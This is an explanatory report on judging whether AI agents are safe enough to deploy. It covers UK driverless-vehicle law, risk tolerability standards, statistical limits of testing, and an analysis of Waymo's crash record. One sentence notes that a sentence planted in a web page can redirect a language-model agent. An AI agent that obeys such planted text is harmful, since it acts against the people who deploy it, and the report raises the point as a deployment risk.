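# Deploying AI agents in physical environments and high-stakes domains: what confidence in deployment requires

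## The deployment decision, the operating domain and tolerable risk

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, in software or through a machine. Examples include a driverless taxi and a program that reads and pays a company's invoices. Engineers build most agents using machine learning. They adjust the numbers inside a model, often billions of them, until its outputs fit a large set of examples, rather than writing a rule for every situation. The resulting system may work very well even though nobody, including its makers, can fully explain how it arrives at a particular output. This hardly matters in a program that recommends films, but it may matter a great deal in a high-stakes domain, a setting where a single error can kill, injure or cause large or irreversible loss.

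Deploying an agent means moving it from testing to a setting where its mistakes have real consequences. The people who deploy it can't know everything about it, so they have to judge whether they know enough. That judgement rests on confidence, which in engineering means a degree of belief, justified by evidence, that a stated safety claim is true. Aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry learned to make such judgements about machines whose designers could explain the parts. People still dispute whether the same methods will work for AI agents, which nobody can fully explain.

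### Who decides, and what they approve

A developer builds the agent and an operator runs it, though one company may do both. In some fields, a regulator must agree before the agent is deployed. Britain's scheme for driverless vehicles is a useful model because it gives each party a defined job. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a single vehicle or a type of vehicle. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", then has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the test it passed. On journeys where nobody in the vehicle is in charge of it, a licensed operator must also detect problems and respond to them. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* describes this operator as also responsible for roadworthiness and breakdowns. In June 2026, this part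 of the Act had not come into force, and the department aimed to have the detailed regulations by the second half of 2027.

Most software agents are deployed without this kind of outside approval. A firm that connects an agent to its purchasing system, for example, usually makes the decision alone. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) offer such firms a scoring scheme for this decision, partly because existing guidance, including US guidance on the models banks use, doesn't cover agents.

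These people approve a particular version of the AI, for a particular task, under stated conditions and with a stated amount of freedom. The conditions (place, weather, task, permissions) make up the operating domain. For a vehicle, this is mostly geography and weather. The Secretary of State has to judge a vehicle by the location and circumstances of its intended travel, and each authorisation has to specify them, so the same car might pass on a dry motorway and fail in a snowbound village. For a software agent, the operating domain is mostly permissions: which accounts it can reach, up to what sum, and whether it may write to people outside the firm.

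The agent's degree of freedom needs to be stated separately, because two agents with the same task and permissions may leave very different roles to the human. Liu and colleagues adopt a five-level scale. At the first level, the user directs every action. At the second, the user and agent plan and act together. At the third, the agent leads but asks for advice, and at the fourth it asks only for approval of certain risky actions. At the fifth, the user can only watch, and any agent at this level goes into the highest of the scheme's three risk tiers, regardless of its other properties.

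Liu and colleagues want a new assessment whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or setting change, and a software update can change its capabilities and tools overnight. The UK Parliament gave the Secretary of State power to vary, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation without the company's agreement, and a single traffic infraction by the vehicle is sufficient grounds. The Secretary of State can also suspend an authorisation on suspicion alone while officials investigate.

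### A trained part in a machine, and a language model with tools

In many machines, the trained model is only one component. In a self-driving vehicle, for example, a neural network (the most common kind of trained model) might turn camera images into a list of nearby objects and their positions. Conventional software, which engineers wrote and can read, then plans a path and controls the brakes. The network can make mistakes, but engineers can say in advance what form its outputs will take, put bounds on them and trace how a wrong output would affect the vehicle. In some designs the network does much more of the driving, but its outputs still only control steering, acceleration and braking.

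A general language-model agent, by contrast, is built around a large language model, which developers train to continue text and which produces only text on its own. It becomes an agent when surrounding software, the harness, turns some of that text into actions such as a database query, a payment or a message to another program. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a loop in which the agent observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts, updates its memory and starts again. A small mistake in an early round can carry into later ones, and some of the actions cannot be undone.

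Nobody can list in advance everything such an agent might do, because a web browser or a command line lets it put together actions its designers never thought of. It also receives both instructions and data as text, so a sentence planted in a web page may redirect it. And its behaviour depends heavily on the harness. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, treat the agent as a configured whole made up of the model, the harness, the environment and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. They cite work on a coding agent whose performance changed with the design of its commands and feedback, although the model stayed the same. A test result therefore applies to the whole configuration, so a company that attaches a well-tested model to new tools has not tested the resulting agent.

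The line between the two kinds is not sharp. Some robots now turn instructions in ordinary language into arm movements. A designer can also make a language-model agent more like a component by allowing it only a few requests of fixed form. A service can check each request before carrying it out and keep a record of it, which is much harder when the agent uses a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would.

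### The terms of a risk

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes hazard from risk. Its *ALARP "at a glance"* defines a hazard as something that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase, and a risk as the likelihood that the hazard will cause that harm, together with a measure of the effect.

For an agent, estimating the likelihood of harm starts with the failure rate, which is the expected number of harmful failures per mile, hour, task or transaction. A failure is "harmful" if it could cause harm, whether or not anyone is hurt that time. The rate therefore includes a taxi running a red light at an empty crossing.

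Severity is the size of the harm. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures of aircraft systems into five classes: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. Catastrophic failures cause several deaths and normally the loss of the aircraft. The FAA sets no limit on the probability of failures with no safety effect. For the other four classes, the permitted probability falls by a factor of about a hundred at each step from minor to catastrophic.

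Two other properties, reversibility and the reach of a failure, matter more for agents than for most older machines. Reversibility is the extent to which someone can undo what the agent did. A draft email is fully reversible, a collision is not, and a mistaken payment is somewhere in between, depending on who received it. Liu and colleagues score agents on reversibility and on "blast radius", the number of people or departments that a failure can reach. A top score on either puts the agent in the high-risk tier. They chose this rule so that averaging could not hide one grave danger among eleven harmless scores.

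Speed of harm, meaning how quickly damage follows a wrong action, determines whether a human check is useful. If a British self-driving car can require the person in the driver's seat to take over, the rules under the 2024 Act must ensure that the person has enough time to prepare and do so. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime and be able to cope if nobody responds. These requirements make sense when the car can detect well in advance that its approved stretch of motorway is ending. But a handover doesn't help when a child runs out from behind a van, and an automated trade may be complete before anyone has read the alert.

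Uncertainty about a risk can come from chance or from lack of knowledge. An operator may know that its vehicles fail once in 100,000 trips, but it cannot predict which trip will fail, however much it studies the problem. This is chance variation. If the operator does not know whether the rate is one in 100,000 or one in 10,000, the uncertainty is epistemic, and more evidence can reduce it. A decision-maker can plan for chance by buying insurance or keeping ambulances ready. Epistemic uncertainty is harder to plan for because the plan itself may rest on the wrong rate. The FAA accordingly tells aircraft makers to justify the assumptions and data behind any calculation that a failure is extremely improbable, and advises that a calculation alone will generally not suffice.

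### Performing well, understood, safe in use

People often run three statements together: that an agent performs well, that its makers understand it, and that it is safe in use.

Performance is how often the agent does its task, so one success is very weak evidence of it. Zhu and Cai insist that showing an agent can do a task does not establish how often it will succeed. They point to tests of customer-service agents in which a system that sometimes completed a task was much less reliable when it had to complete the task on every attempt.

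Understanding concerns a model's internal behaviour, the computation that produces its outputs. Interpretability is the study of what a trained model's internal parts represent and do. Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish useful explanations, which make falsifiable claims about why an agent acted, from after-the-fact accounts, which may only rationalise what it did.

Safety in use means freedom from unacceptable risk, the usual engineering phrase, which Al-Refai and colleagues repeat. This safety is a property of the whole arrangement, including the agent's permissions, the safeguards around it and the people nearby.

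How well a system is understood, how well it performs and how safe it is can vary independently. An engineer can read every line of a ten-line braking rule and still ship a car that brakes too late on ice. A warehouse robot may drop one box in five for reasons nobody can reconstruct, yet be safe for the staff because it works behind a fence and opening the gate cuts its power. A payments agent that gets 999 of every 1,000 invoices right could still ruin the firm with the remaining one if nothing limits the sum it can send.

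Performance and understanding are still evidence of safety. Good performance in realistic conditions shows that failures are infrequent in those conditions, and real understanding of an agent might show how it would act in untested ones. But neither is the same as safety, and other evidence may support the same conclusion. Opacity by itself rules out AI in high-stakes uses only if no other evidence can take the place of understanding. British ministers have not adopted that premise for cars. In *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the principles for judging whether a vehicle drives safely, the Department for Transport considered a principle of explainability but left it out because it judged that other parts of the regulations would handle it better. The ten draft principles are about how the vehicle behaves.

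Zhu and Cai draw a related distinction between three ways an agent can improve: it may choose its actions better, have more actions available, or come with better means of authorising, checking and undoing what it does. In the work they reviewed, the first two were often better documented than the third. Their paper is a critical review of selected examples, so this finding is an impression of the field rather than a count. It still suggests that buyers should press for evidence of how an agent's actions are authorised, checked and undone.

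### Four ways of saying what is tolerable

A tolerable risk is the rate and severity of harm that those responsible have agreed to accept. The form of this agreement varies widely between industries.

Aviation has the most famous number. For each failure condition that would be catastrophic, the FAA looks for an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or lower. The figure goes back to British regulators in the 1960s, who were working on Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of these came from the aircraft's systems, which gave one in ten million. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and shared the allowance out equally:

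$$10^{-6} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

A thousand aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for thirty years, would fly 90 million hours in total. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 9 per cent chance of occurring at least once in that time.

Besides meeting the number, a design must ensure that no single failure can lead to catastrophe, however improbable the maker believes that failure to be, with narrow exceptions for failures that are physically implausible or need extremely remote conditions. The FAA also warns against reading the figures as goals for the accident rate. They apply to hazards that engineers can control statistically, which broadly means parts that break at known rates. For design mistakes in systems too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA relies instead on "development assurance", a disciplined process of writing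 down requirements and verifying that the design meets them. A blind spot in a neural network is much more like a design mistake than a worn bearing, and no engineer wrote the requirement that it violates. So the figure is much harder to apply to trained models than people who quote it suppose.

British employers must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a standard with no fixed number. The Court of Appeal gave the phrase its meaning in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). An employer weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and must take the measure unless that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In HSE's examples, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. Unlike ordinary cost-benefit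 analysis, this test can require a measure that costs more than its benefits are worth.

ALARP is usually applied within a larger scheme of three regions, which Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues describe in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable, and those in between are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable. HSE published the first version of its tolerability document for nuclear power in February 1988, on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, and extended the approach beyond the nuclear industry in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). When a new technology has no established good practice, HSE expects a firm to follow whatever good practice exists, then ask what more it could do, on the presumption that it will do it. Applying ALARP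 honestly also means acknowledging that harm will sometimes occur.

Carmakers use a third phrase, the absence of unreasonable risk. The older international standard, ISO 26262, applies it to malfunctions. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) extends it to harm that occurs when every part works as built but the function was badly specified or is not good enough, such as when a camera system loses a cyclist against a low sun. In the introduction, ISO (2022) asks for the absence of unreasonable risk from every hazard of both kinds. This suits trained models, whose characteristic failures involve no breakage. Its weakness is that the word "unreasonable" sets no numerical limit, so somebody has to judge how much risk is acceptable.

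Finally, tolerable risk can be set by comparison with human drivers. The UK Parliament required safety principles meant to make driverless vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads safer than they would otherwise be. In its draft of June 2026, the Department for Transport chose a standard "equivalent to" that of such drivers over one "higher than" it. This is still stricter than matching the average driver, who is sometimes tired, distracted or drunk. The department argued that nobody had defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that adopting one would depart from a draft United Nations regulation (which itself uses both this comparison and "unreasonable risk") and delay any life-saving benefits of the technology.

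It also declined to set a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Early fleets will be too small to yield statistically significant results, the quality of crash records varies between police forces, and collision data only become available once vehicles are on the road. Officials would instead assess whether a vehicle anticipates hazards, adapts to weather and keeps within its limits. The department says that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will, taken together, be as safe as those drivers. This assumption is plausible, but a vehicle could behave well throughout an assessment and still have a rare, lethal defect that no human has. The yearly monitoring that the Act provides for would have to detect it.

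A vehicle can meet some of the four standards and fail others. For example, a hypothetical taxi fleet might injure half as many people per mile as average drivers do, but have cameras that occasionally fail to recognise a person lying in the road and no second sensor to catch the error.

- If the test were simply to beat the average driver, an option that the Law Commissions put to consultation before the 2024 Act, the fleet would pass comfortably.
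- Against "careful and competent" it is in trouble, because a careful driver would normally see someone lying in the road.
- Under the carmakers' standard a good average cannot excuse the defect. Each hazard needs its own answer, and the question becomes whether this one is rare enough to be reasonable.
- For ALARP the price of a remedy decides. If a cheap radar would fix the problem, the operator must fit it, even if the fleet is already far safer than human drivers.
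- By aviation's rule the design fails at once. One error can kill, and nothing independent stands behind it.

The standards compare the vehicle with different things (a human, a hazard list, a possible improvement, an absolute limit), so more data about the fleet would not resolve these disagreements. Choosing a standard means deciding what the people exposed to the risk are owed.

### From a harm target to a failure rate

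Whatever the standard, a developer eventually needs a figure for the agent itself. Tolerable harms refer to people hurt or money lost, while engineers measure failures. A simple division connects them:

$$\text{permitted failure rate} = \frac{\text{tolerable harms per year}}{\text{tasks per year} \times \text{share of failures that cause harm}}$$

Suppose a city will accept two serious injuries a year from failures of a driverless taxi fleet, the fleet makes 10 million trips a year, and one failure in fifty causes a serious injury. The tolerable injury rate is then one in 5 million trips. The tolerable failure rate is fifty times higher, or one in 100,000 trips. This allows the fleet 100 failures a year, of which two, on average, will cause a serious injury.

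If the operator narrows the operating domain to streets with a low speed limit, trips fall to 4 million, and only one failure in 500 causes a serious injury because collisions are gentler. If the city still accepts two injuries a year, the permitted failure rate rises to one in 4,000 trips, twenty-five times the earlier rate. Part of that increase comes from exposing each passenger to more risk, because the service has shrunk but its allowance of injuries has not. Holding the risk per trip constant cuts the allowance to 0.8 injuries a year and the permitted rate to one failure in 10,000 trips. The remaining tenfold increase comes entirely from the smaller share of failures that cause serious injury.

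| Operating domain | Trips a year | Tolerable serious injuries a year | Share of failures that injure | Permitted failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole city | 10 million | 2 | 2% | 1 in 100,000 trips |
| Slow streets, same yearly total | 4 million | 2 | 0.2% | 1 in 4,000 trips |
| Slow streets, same risk per trip | 4 million | 0.8 | 0.2% | 1 in 10,000 trips |
| Fast roads, same risk per trip | 4 million | 0.8 | 10% | 1 in 500,000 trips |

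The last row shows that a smaller domain can require a lower failure rate. The permitted rate on fast roads is a fifth of the rate for the whole city, because a failure at high speed is much more likely to injure somebody. Developers might well prefer fast roads anyway, since they have fewer pedestrians and simpler layouts. The agent's actual failure rate will also differ there. A vehicle might fail less often on fast roads than among parked cars and children, and if the difference is more than a factor of five, fast roads are still the better place to start. An operator has to compare the permitted and actual failure rates in each domain.

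Narrowing a software agent's domain usually means cutting its permissions. Suppose an agent pays 500,000 invoices a year for a firm that will tolerate five irrecoverable losses above £10,000 in that time. If one wrong payment in 25 causes such a loss, the agent can make one error per 4,000 payments. If the firm instead sends every invoice above £10,000 to a person, no single error by the agent can cause such a loss, so this target no longer limits the agent's error rate. The firm must then consider its targets for smaller losses and the chance that one error repeats across hundreds of small payments before anyone notices. The calculation above doesn't account for repeated errors because it treats each failure as a separate event.

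The least certain figure in the calculation is usually the share of failures that cause harm. An operator knows how many trips it runs and can negotiate the tolerable harm. For a new kind of agent, though, it has to estimate the share from simulations, near misses or human accidents that may not resemble the machine's. This uncertainty is epistemic, and an error in the estimate makes the result wrong by the same factor. If the true share in the whole-city example were 20 per cent instead of 2, a fleet that exactly met its permitted rate of one failure in 100,000 trips would seriously injure twenty people a year.

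## What tests and operating records can prove

Once a developer has a permitted failure rate, someone has to show that the agent's actual rate is lower. The most direct evidence is a count of trips or payments and of the harmful failures among them. The lower the permitted rate, the less a count of zero failures proves, and at the lowest rates it proves very little.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose harmful failures arrive at random, independently of one another, at a constant average rate λ per mile. Their number in n miles then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, and the chance of seeing none is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs enough clean miles that a system failing at exactly λ would have had only a 5 per cent chance of producing them:

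$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln 20}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}$$

So the test must run about three times as long as the average time between failures for a system exactly at the limit. The 95 per cent means that a system with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that this particular system has a 95 per cent probability of being safe.

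Proving a modest target takes relatively few trials. The taxi fleet with a permitted rate of one failure in 100,000 trips would need 300,000 clean trips, which it would complete in eleven days at 10 million trips a year. The invoice agent with a limit of one error per 4,000 payments would need 12,000 correct payments. The expense is in checking them, since an error that nobody notices counts as a success.

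Showing that a system meets aviation's figure of one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years of operation by a single machine. The thousand aircraft imagined earlier would supply 3 per cent of that over their thirty years of service.

Road deaths fall in between. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death just to show that they are no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to do this. Estimating their death rate to within 20 per cent would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for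 the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) pointed out that cars released early might improve faster and save more lives overall, unless a bad crash turned the public against them.

Peter Bishop, a safety engineer at the consultancy Adelard, suggested counting crashes of all kinds, which are more common than fatal ones. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), a message to a mailing list on system safety, he read off RAND's graph that a million miles would be enough. He reasoned that seat belts and airbags will still prevent crashes from becoming deaths when nobody is driving. This is sound as long as the share of crashes that are fatal stays the same as with human drivers.

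A test can still show that the failure rate is below λ if failures occur, but it has to be longer. With one failure, the chance of seeing at most one at a failure rate of λ must be 5 per cent, so $e^{-\lambda n}(1+\lambda n)=0.05$ and n is about 4.74/λ. With two failures, n is about 6.30/λ.

| Limit to demonstrate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100,000 trips | 300,000 trips | 474,000 trips | 630,000 trips |
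| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 435 million miles | 578 million miles |
| 1 per billion hours | 3.0 billion hours | 4.7 billion hours | 6.3 billion hours |

The tester has to choose a column before the test starts. If the tester plans to allow no failures but extends the test to 4.74/λ after the first one, a system exactly at the limit has about a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent, and each further extension raises that chance.

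All of this holds only if the rate is constant. The system must stay the same during the test and afterwards, so a software update breaks the assumption. The test miles must also resemble later ones, and they no longer do when the system moves to a new city.

### The 1993 arguments

In 1993 two pairs of researchers asked whether a better method could get around these numbers for software, and both concluded that none could. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined the statistical approaches in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Running many copies in parallel shortens the wait, but 10,000 computers would still need 34 years for the billion-hour target. Reliability-growth models fit a curve to the falling failure rate during debugging and extend it, but the faults that cause frequent failures surface first. The remaining faults cause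 failures ever more rarely, so each further improvement takes longer to observe, and the curve soon has to be extended far beyond the data. A second, separately written program helps only if the two programs fail independently, which would itself need proof.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, put the difficulty in terms of belief. Take an assessor who starts with no opinion, so that every failure rate is as plausible as any other, and who then watches a program run for t hours without failing. The probability that it will survive another s hours is

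$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

When s equals t, this is one half. A program that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for a thousand more, and for even odds on a billion hours, the assessor must already have seen a billion. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as a disciplined development process, the record of earlier products or a mathematical proof about part of the code. They thought all of it was worth having, but none of it could close the gap of several orders of magnitude between what testing shows and what a claim of one in a billion requires.

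Both papers are about what anyone can know about a system's safety before it enters service, and neither shows that any system is dangerous. Airliners have depended on software for decades with a very good record, but that record came after the decision to fly them. Safety is harder to establish beforehand for trained models. Butler and Finelli, like Littlewood and Strigini, were writing about programs that engineers wrote line by line. An inspector can sometimes argue that a short program of that sort contains no faults of a given kind, which no amount of running it could show, but can rarely make that argument about a network with billions of parameters.

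### Conservative Bayesian inference

Starting from no opinion is also unrealistic. By the first mile on a public road, the engineers have seen results from simulations, track tests and the previous version, and ignoring those results wastes evidence. Bayesian statistics lets them include this evidence as a prior, a distribution of belief over every possible failure rate. But nobody has beliefs that detailed. Analysts tend to pick a convenient distribution, and when the data contain few or no failures, the answer may depend mostly on that choice.

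Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor, who states one or two beliefs they can defend. The method then finds the most pessimistic distribution consistent with those beliefs. Bishop developed it with Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood and others in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied a version of it to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019).

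In a simple form, the assessor wants to show that the failure rate is no higher than p, and believes with probability θ that it is no higher than some better figure ε. The pessimistic arrangement puts all the favourable belief at ε, the least favourable place for it, and all the doubt just above p, where a bad system has the best chance of passing the test. After n miles without failure, the probability that the rate meets the target is at least

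$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}+(1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

An assessor who is already 90 per cent sure that the car's death rate is at most a tenth of RAND's figure for human drivers needs about 76 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent sure that the rate is no higher than the human one. An assessor who starts out 50 per cent sure needs 300 million miles, and one who starts out 10 per cent sure needs 524 million. RAND's classical test requires 275 million, so a doubtful assessor needs more miles than the test does. The two approaches can differ because the classical test does not give the probability that the car is safe.

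Under this method, testing can raise confidence that the car meets the target only if the assessor already has some belief that the car is better than the target. If the assessor's belief concerns only the target itself, ε equals p, the exponentials cancel, and the result is θ however far the car drives. This happens because the pessimistic distribution then places the good and bad possibilities right next to each other at the target, too close for clean miles to distinguish between them.

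A single death can sharply reduce the confidence that a driving record supports. Suppose an assessor began 90 per cent confident that a car meets the target death rate, and is 99.4 per cent confident after 300 million miles without a death. Had there been one death in those miles, the guaranteed confidence would be zero. The worst-case prior distribution would then place the entire 90 per cent on a perfect car, which the death rules out. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by adding a floor, a death rate that the assessor is certain no real car could beat. But the result then depends on where the floor is set. At a thousandth of the target rate, the guaranteed confidence is 19 per cent, and at a hundredth it is 70 per cent. It is hard to see what evidence would decide between the two floors.

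The prior belief needs evidence too. For a small protection program in a nuclear plant, inspection and proof might justify 90 per cent belief in a very low failure rate. For a driving system built on neural networks, the same belief would have to rest on simulation, on its predecessors and perhaps on some insight into how the networks work. An assessor with good grounds for that belief would need 76 million miles, while one who didn't understand the system well enough to justify it would need 524 million. For the billion-hour target, even an assessor with 90 per cent belief in a rate ten times better would need 830 million failure-free hours, or some 95,000 years.

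### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has the best operating record of any trained system of this kind, and almost no other company publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the main peer-reviewed analysis, written by the company's own researchers. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. The Waymo crash data come from reports that operators must file with the US road safety agency, NHTSA, under its Standing General Order. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same places, vehicle types and road types. Kusano and colleagues included every crash regardless of blame, and for both Waymo and human drivers they counted the vehicles involved rather than the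 crashes. Police records average 1.8 vehicles per crash, so counting each human crash only once would have made Waymo's crash rate look nearly twice as high relative to the human rate.

They found statistically significant reductions in crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment and with a suspected serious injury or worse. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were reduced by 96 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 87 to 99). None of eleven crash types was significantly worse. The serious-injury result was based on only two crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to a news report, *Waymo is still good at avoiding serious distraction and death*, which also gives counts of 48 injury crashes and 18 crashes with airbag deployments.

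Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026, and made the data downloadable. The counts below are calculated from the rates and differences it publishes. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals for Waymo's count. They are slightly too narrow because they treat the human benchmark as known exactly.

| Crash outcome | Expected at human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
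|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo's reduction in serious-injury crashes has stayed fairly steady as the miles grew. It was 92 per cent in the update at 170 million miles and 94 per cent at 220 million, as Waymo (2026) reported in June. The estimates for individual cities are less certain. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance. A fleet no better than human drivers would have had none about 15 per cent of the time.

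Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes, 88 of the 183, are front-to-rear collisions, where the reduction is only 48 per cent. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, helps explain why. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. A car has less control over being hit from behind, and other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often, though the uncertainty interval just includes no difference.

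The Institute's study also addresses the most common complaint, that Waymo evaluates its own safety. Quartz, summarising the Los Angeles Times, notes that critics want more independent evaluation. Teoh and colleagues read the narratives of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They excluded 78 per cent as too minor. Based on the remaining crashes, Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with an interval of 0.25 to 0.40. The judgement is subjective, but they counted the "maybe" cases against Waymo. The comparison still relies on Waymo's own mileage figures, because no national rule requires companies to report mileage. Other operators can't be compared in this way. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes them by studying the mix of crash types instead, a method that doesn't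 require mileage but can't produce crash rates.

The choice of benchmark affects the results more than who wrote the study. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Part of the gap arises because Waymo corrects for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. In Phoenix that correction accounts for the whole difference between the two benchmarks (1.95 against 1.33), but in San Francisco it raises 1.27 only to about 1.9. Geography probably explains the rest, because Teoh and colleagues took the whole urbanised area, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense districts where its cars drive most. That weighting is defensible, as those streets are more dangerous for everybody, but it also makes Waymo's advantage look bigger. Using their own lower benchmark, Teoh and colleagues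 still found 76 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, though only 35 per cent fewer crashes overall. In Austin they found a slightly higher crash rate than for human drivers, based on only two crashes.

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes across all cities would fall from 82 to about 74 per cent, and the number of crashes avoided would fall from 841 to roughly 510. Waymo (2026) therefore overstates the evidence in calling the data "unequivocal" that at least 841 people escaped injury. The serious-injury and airbag comparisons have no such correction, which if anything biases them against the company.

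Another objection is that Waymo is compared with the average driver, not the "careful and competent" driver of British law. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can compute their crash rate. The nearest substitute is a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers of recent car models, who have better equipment than average but aren't necessarily more careful.

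Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures, but they can't explain much of the 82 per cent reduction. In about half of Waymo's crashes in the Institute's study, nobody was in the Waymo car to be hurt. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in crashes that set off an airbag is also 82 per cent.

The restriction to surface streets narrows the claim without biasing it, because the human figures also leave out freeways. The record supports a claim only about mapped city streets without appreciable snow, and Teoh and colleagues warn against applying it to new places or other companies. The crash rate is also an average over many software versions. Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week at the time of its 170-million-mile update. If the whole fleet ran one version for six weeks at that pace, it would drive 24 million miles. If it had no serious crashes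 in that time, the version's rate would be below 0.125 per million miles, compared with the human rate of 0.21. A narrower defect could still go unnoticed, and the cars' failures around school buses and on flooded roads do not stand out in a count of crashes.

### What the record supports about deaths

Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles had been involved in three fatal collisions as of late August 2026. In two of them, a human driver struck an empty Waymo from behind, once in stopped traffic and once as it slowed to turn into a parking lot. In the third, a human driver reportedly hit a pedestrian, whose body was thrown against the side of an empty Waymo. Nobody held the Waymo at fault in any of these collisions.

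Three Waymo vehicles were involved in fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles, a rate of 1.1 per 100 million. Teoh and colleagues report a human rate of 2.2 per 100 million, based on 4,895 involvements in about 222 billion miles on surface roads in the same areas. RAND's human figure of 1.09 is not comparable because it counts deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes. At the human rate of 2.2, Waymo's mileage would have produced about six involvements. A fleet with that rate would have three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time, or somewhat less often once the miles of July and August are added. The record therefore suggests that Waymo's vehicles cause fewer deaths than human drivers, but does not establish it. Even the estimate of six may be too high, since the human figure includes faster roads than Waymo mostly uses. Waymo says that it lacks the miles for a significant result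 on deaths and does not report them separately.

Waymos have caused no deaths in 271 million miles, just short of RAND's threshold of 275 million. But a comparison that counts only deaths a Waymo caused must also exclude deaths that somebody else caused from the human figure. That would lower the human figure and raise the necessary mileage.

The fall in serious injuries is better evidence, though indirect. If deaths fell in proportion, Waymo would be saving many lives. Human drivers, on these benchmarks, have about ten serious-or-worse crashes for each fatal one. Waymo's tallies are three serious-or-worse crashes and three fatal ones, though the two tallies run to different dates and may not cover the same crashes. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but they are a reason not to assume that the human ratio applies to Waymo. Waymo has also replayed in simulation the fatal crashes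 that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it took the part of the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it took the part of the other driver. Because the simulation replays crashes caused by human mistakes, it cannot include a mistake that only a machine would make.

### Language-model agents and time horizons

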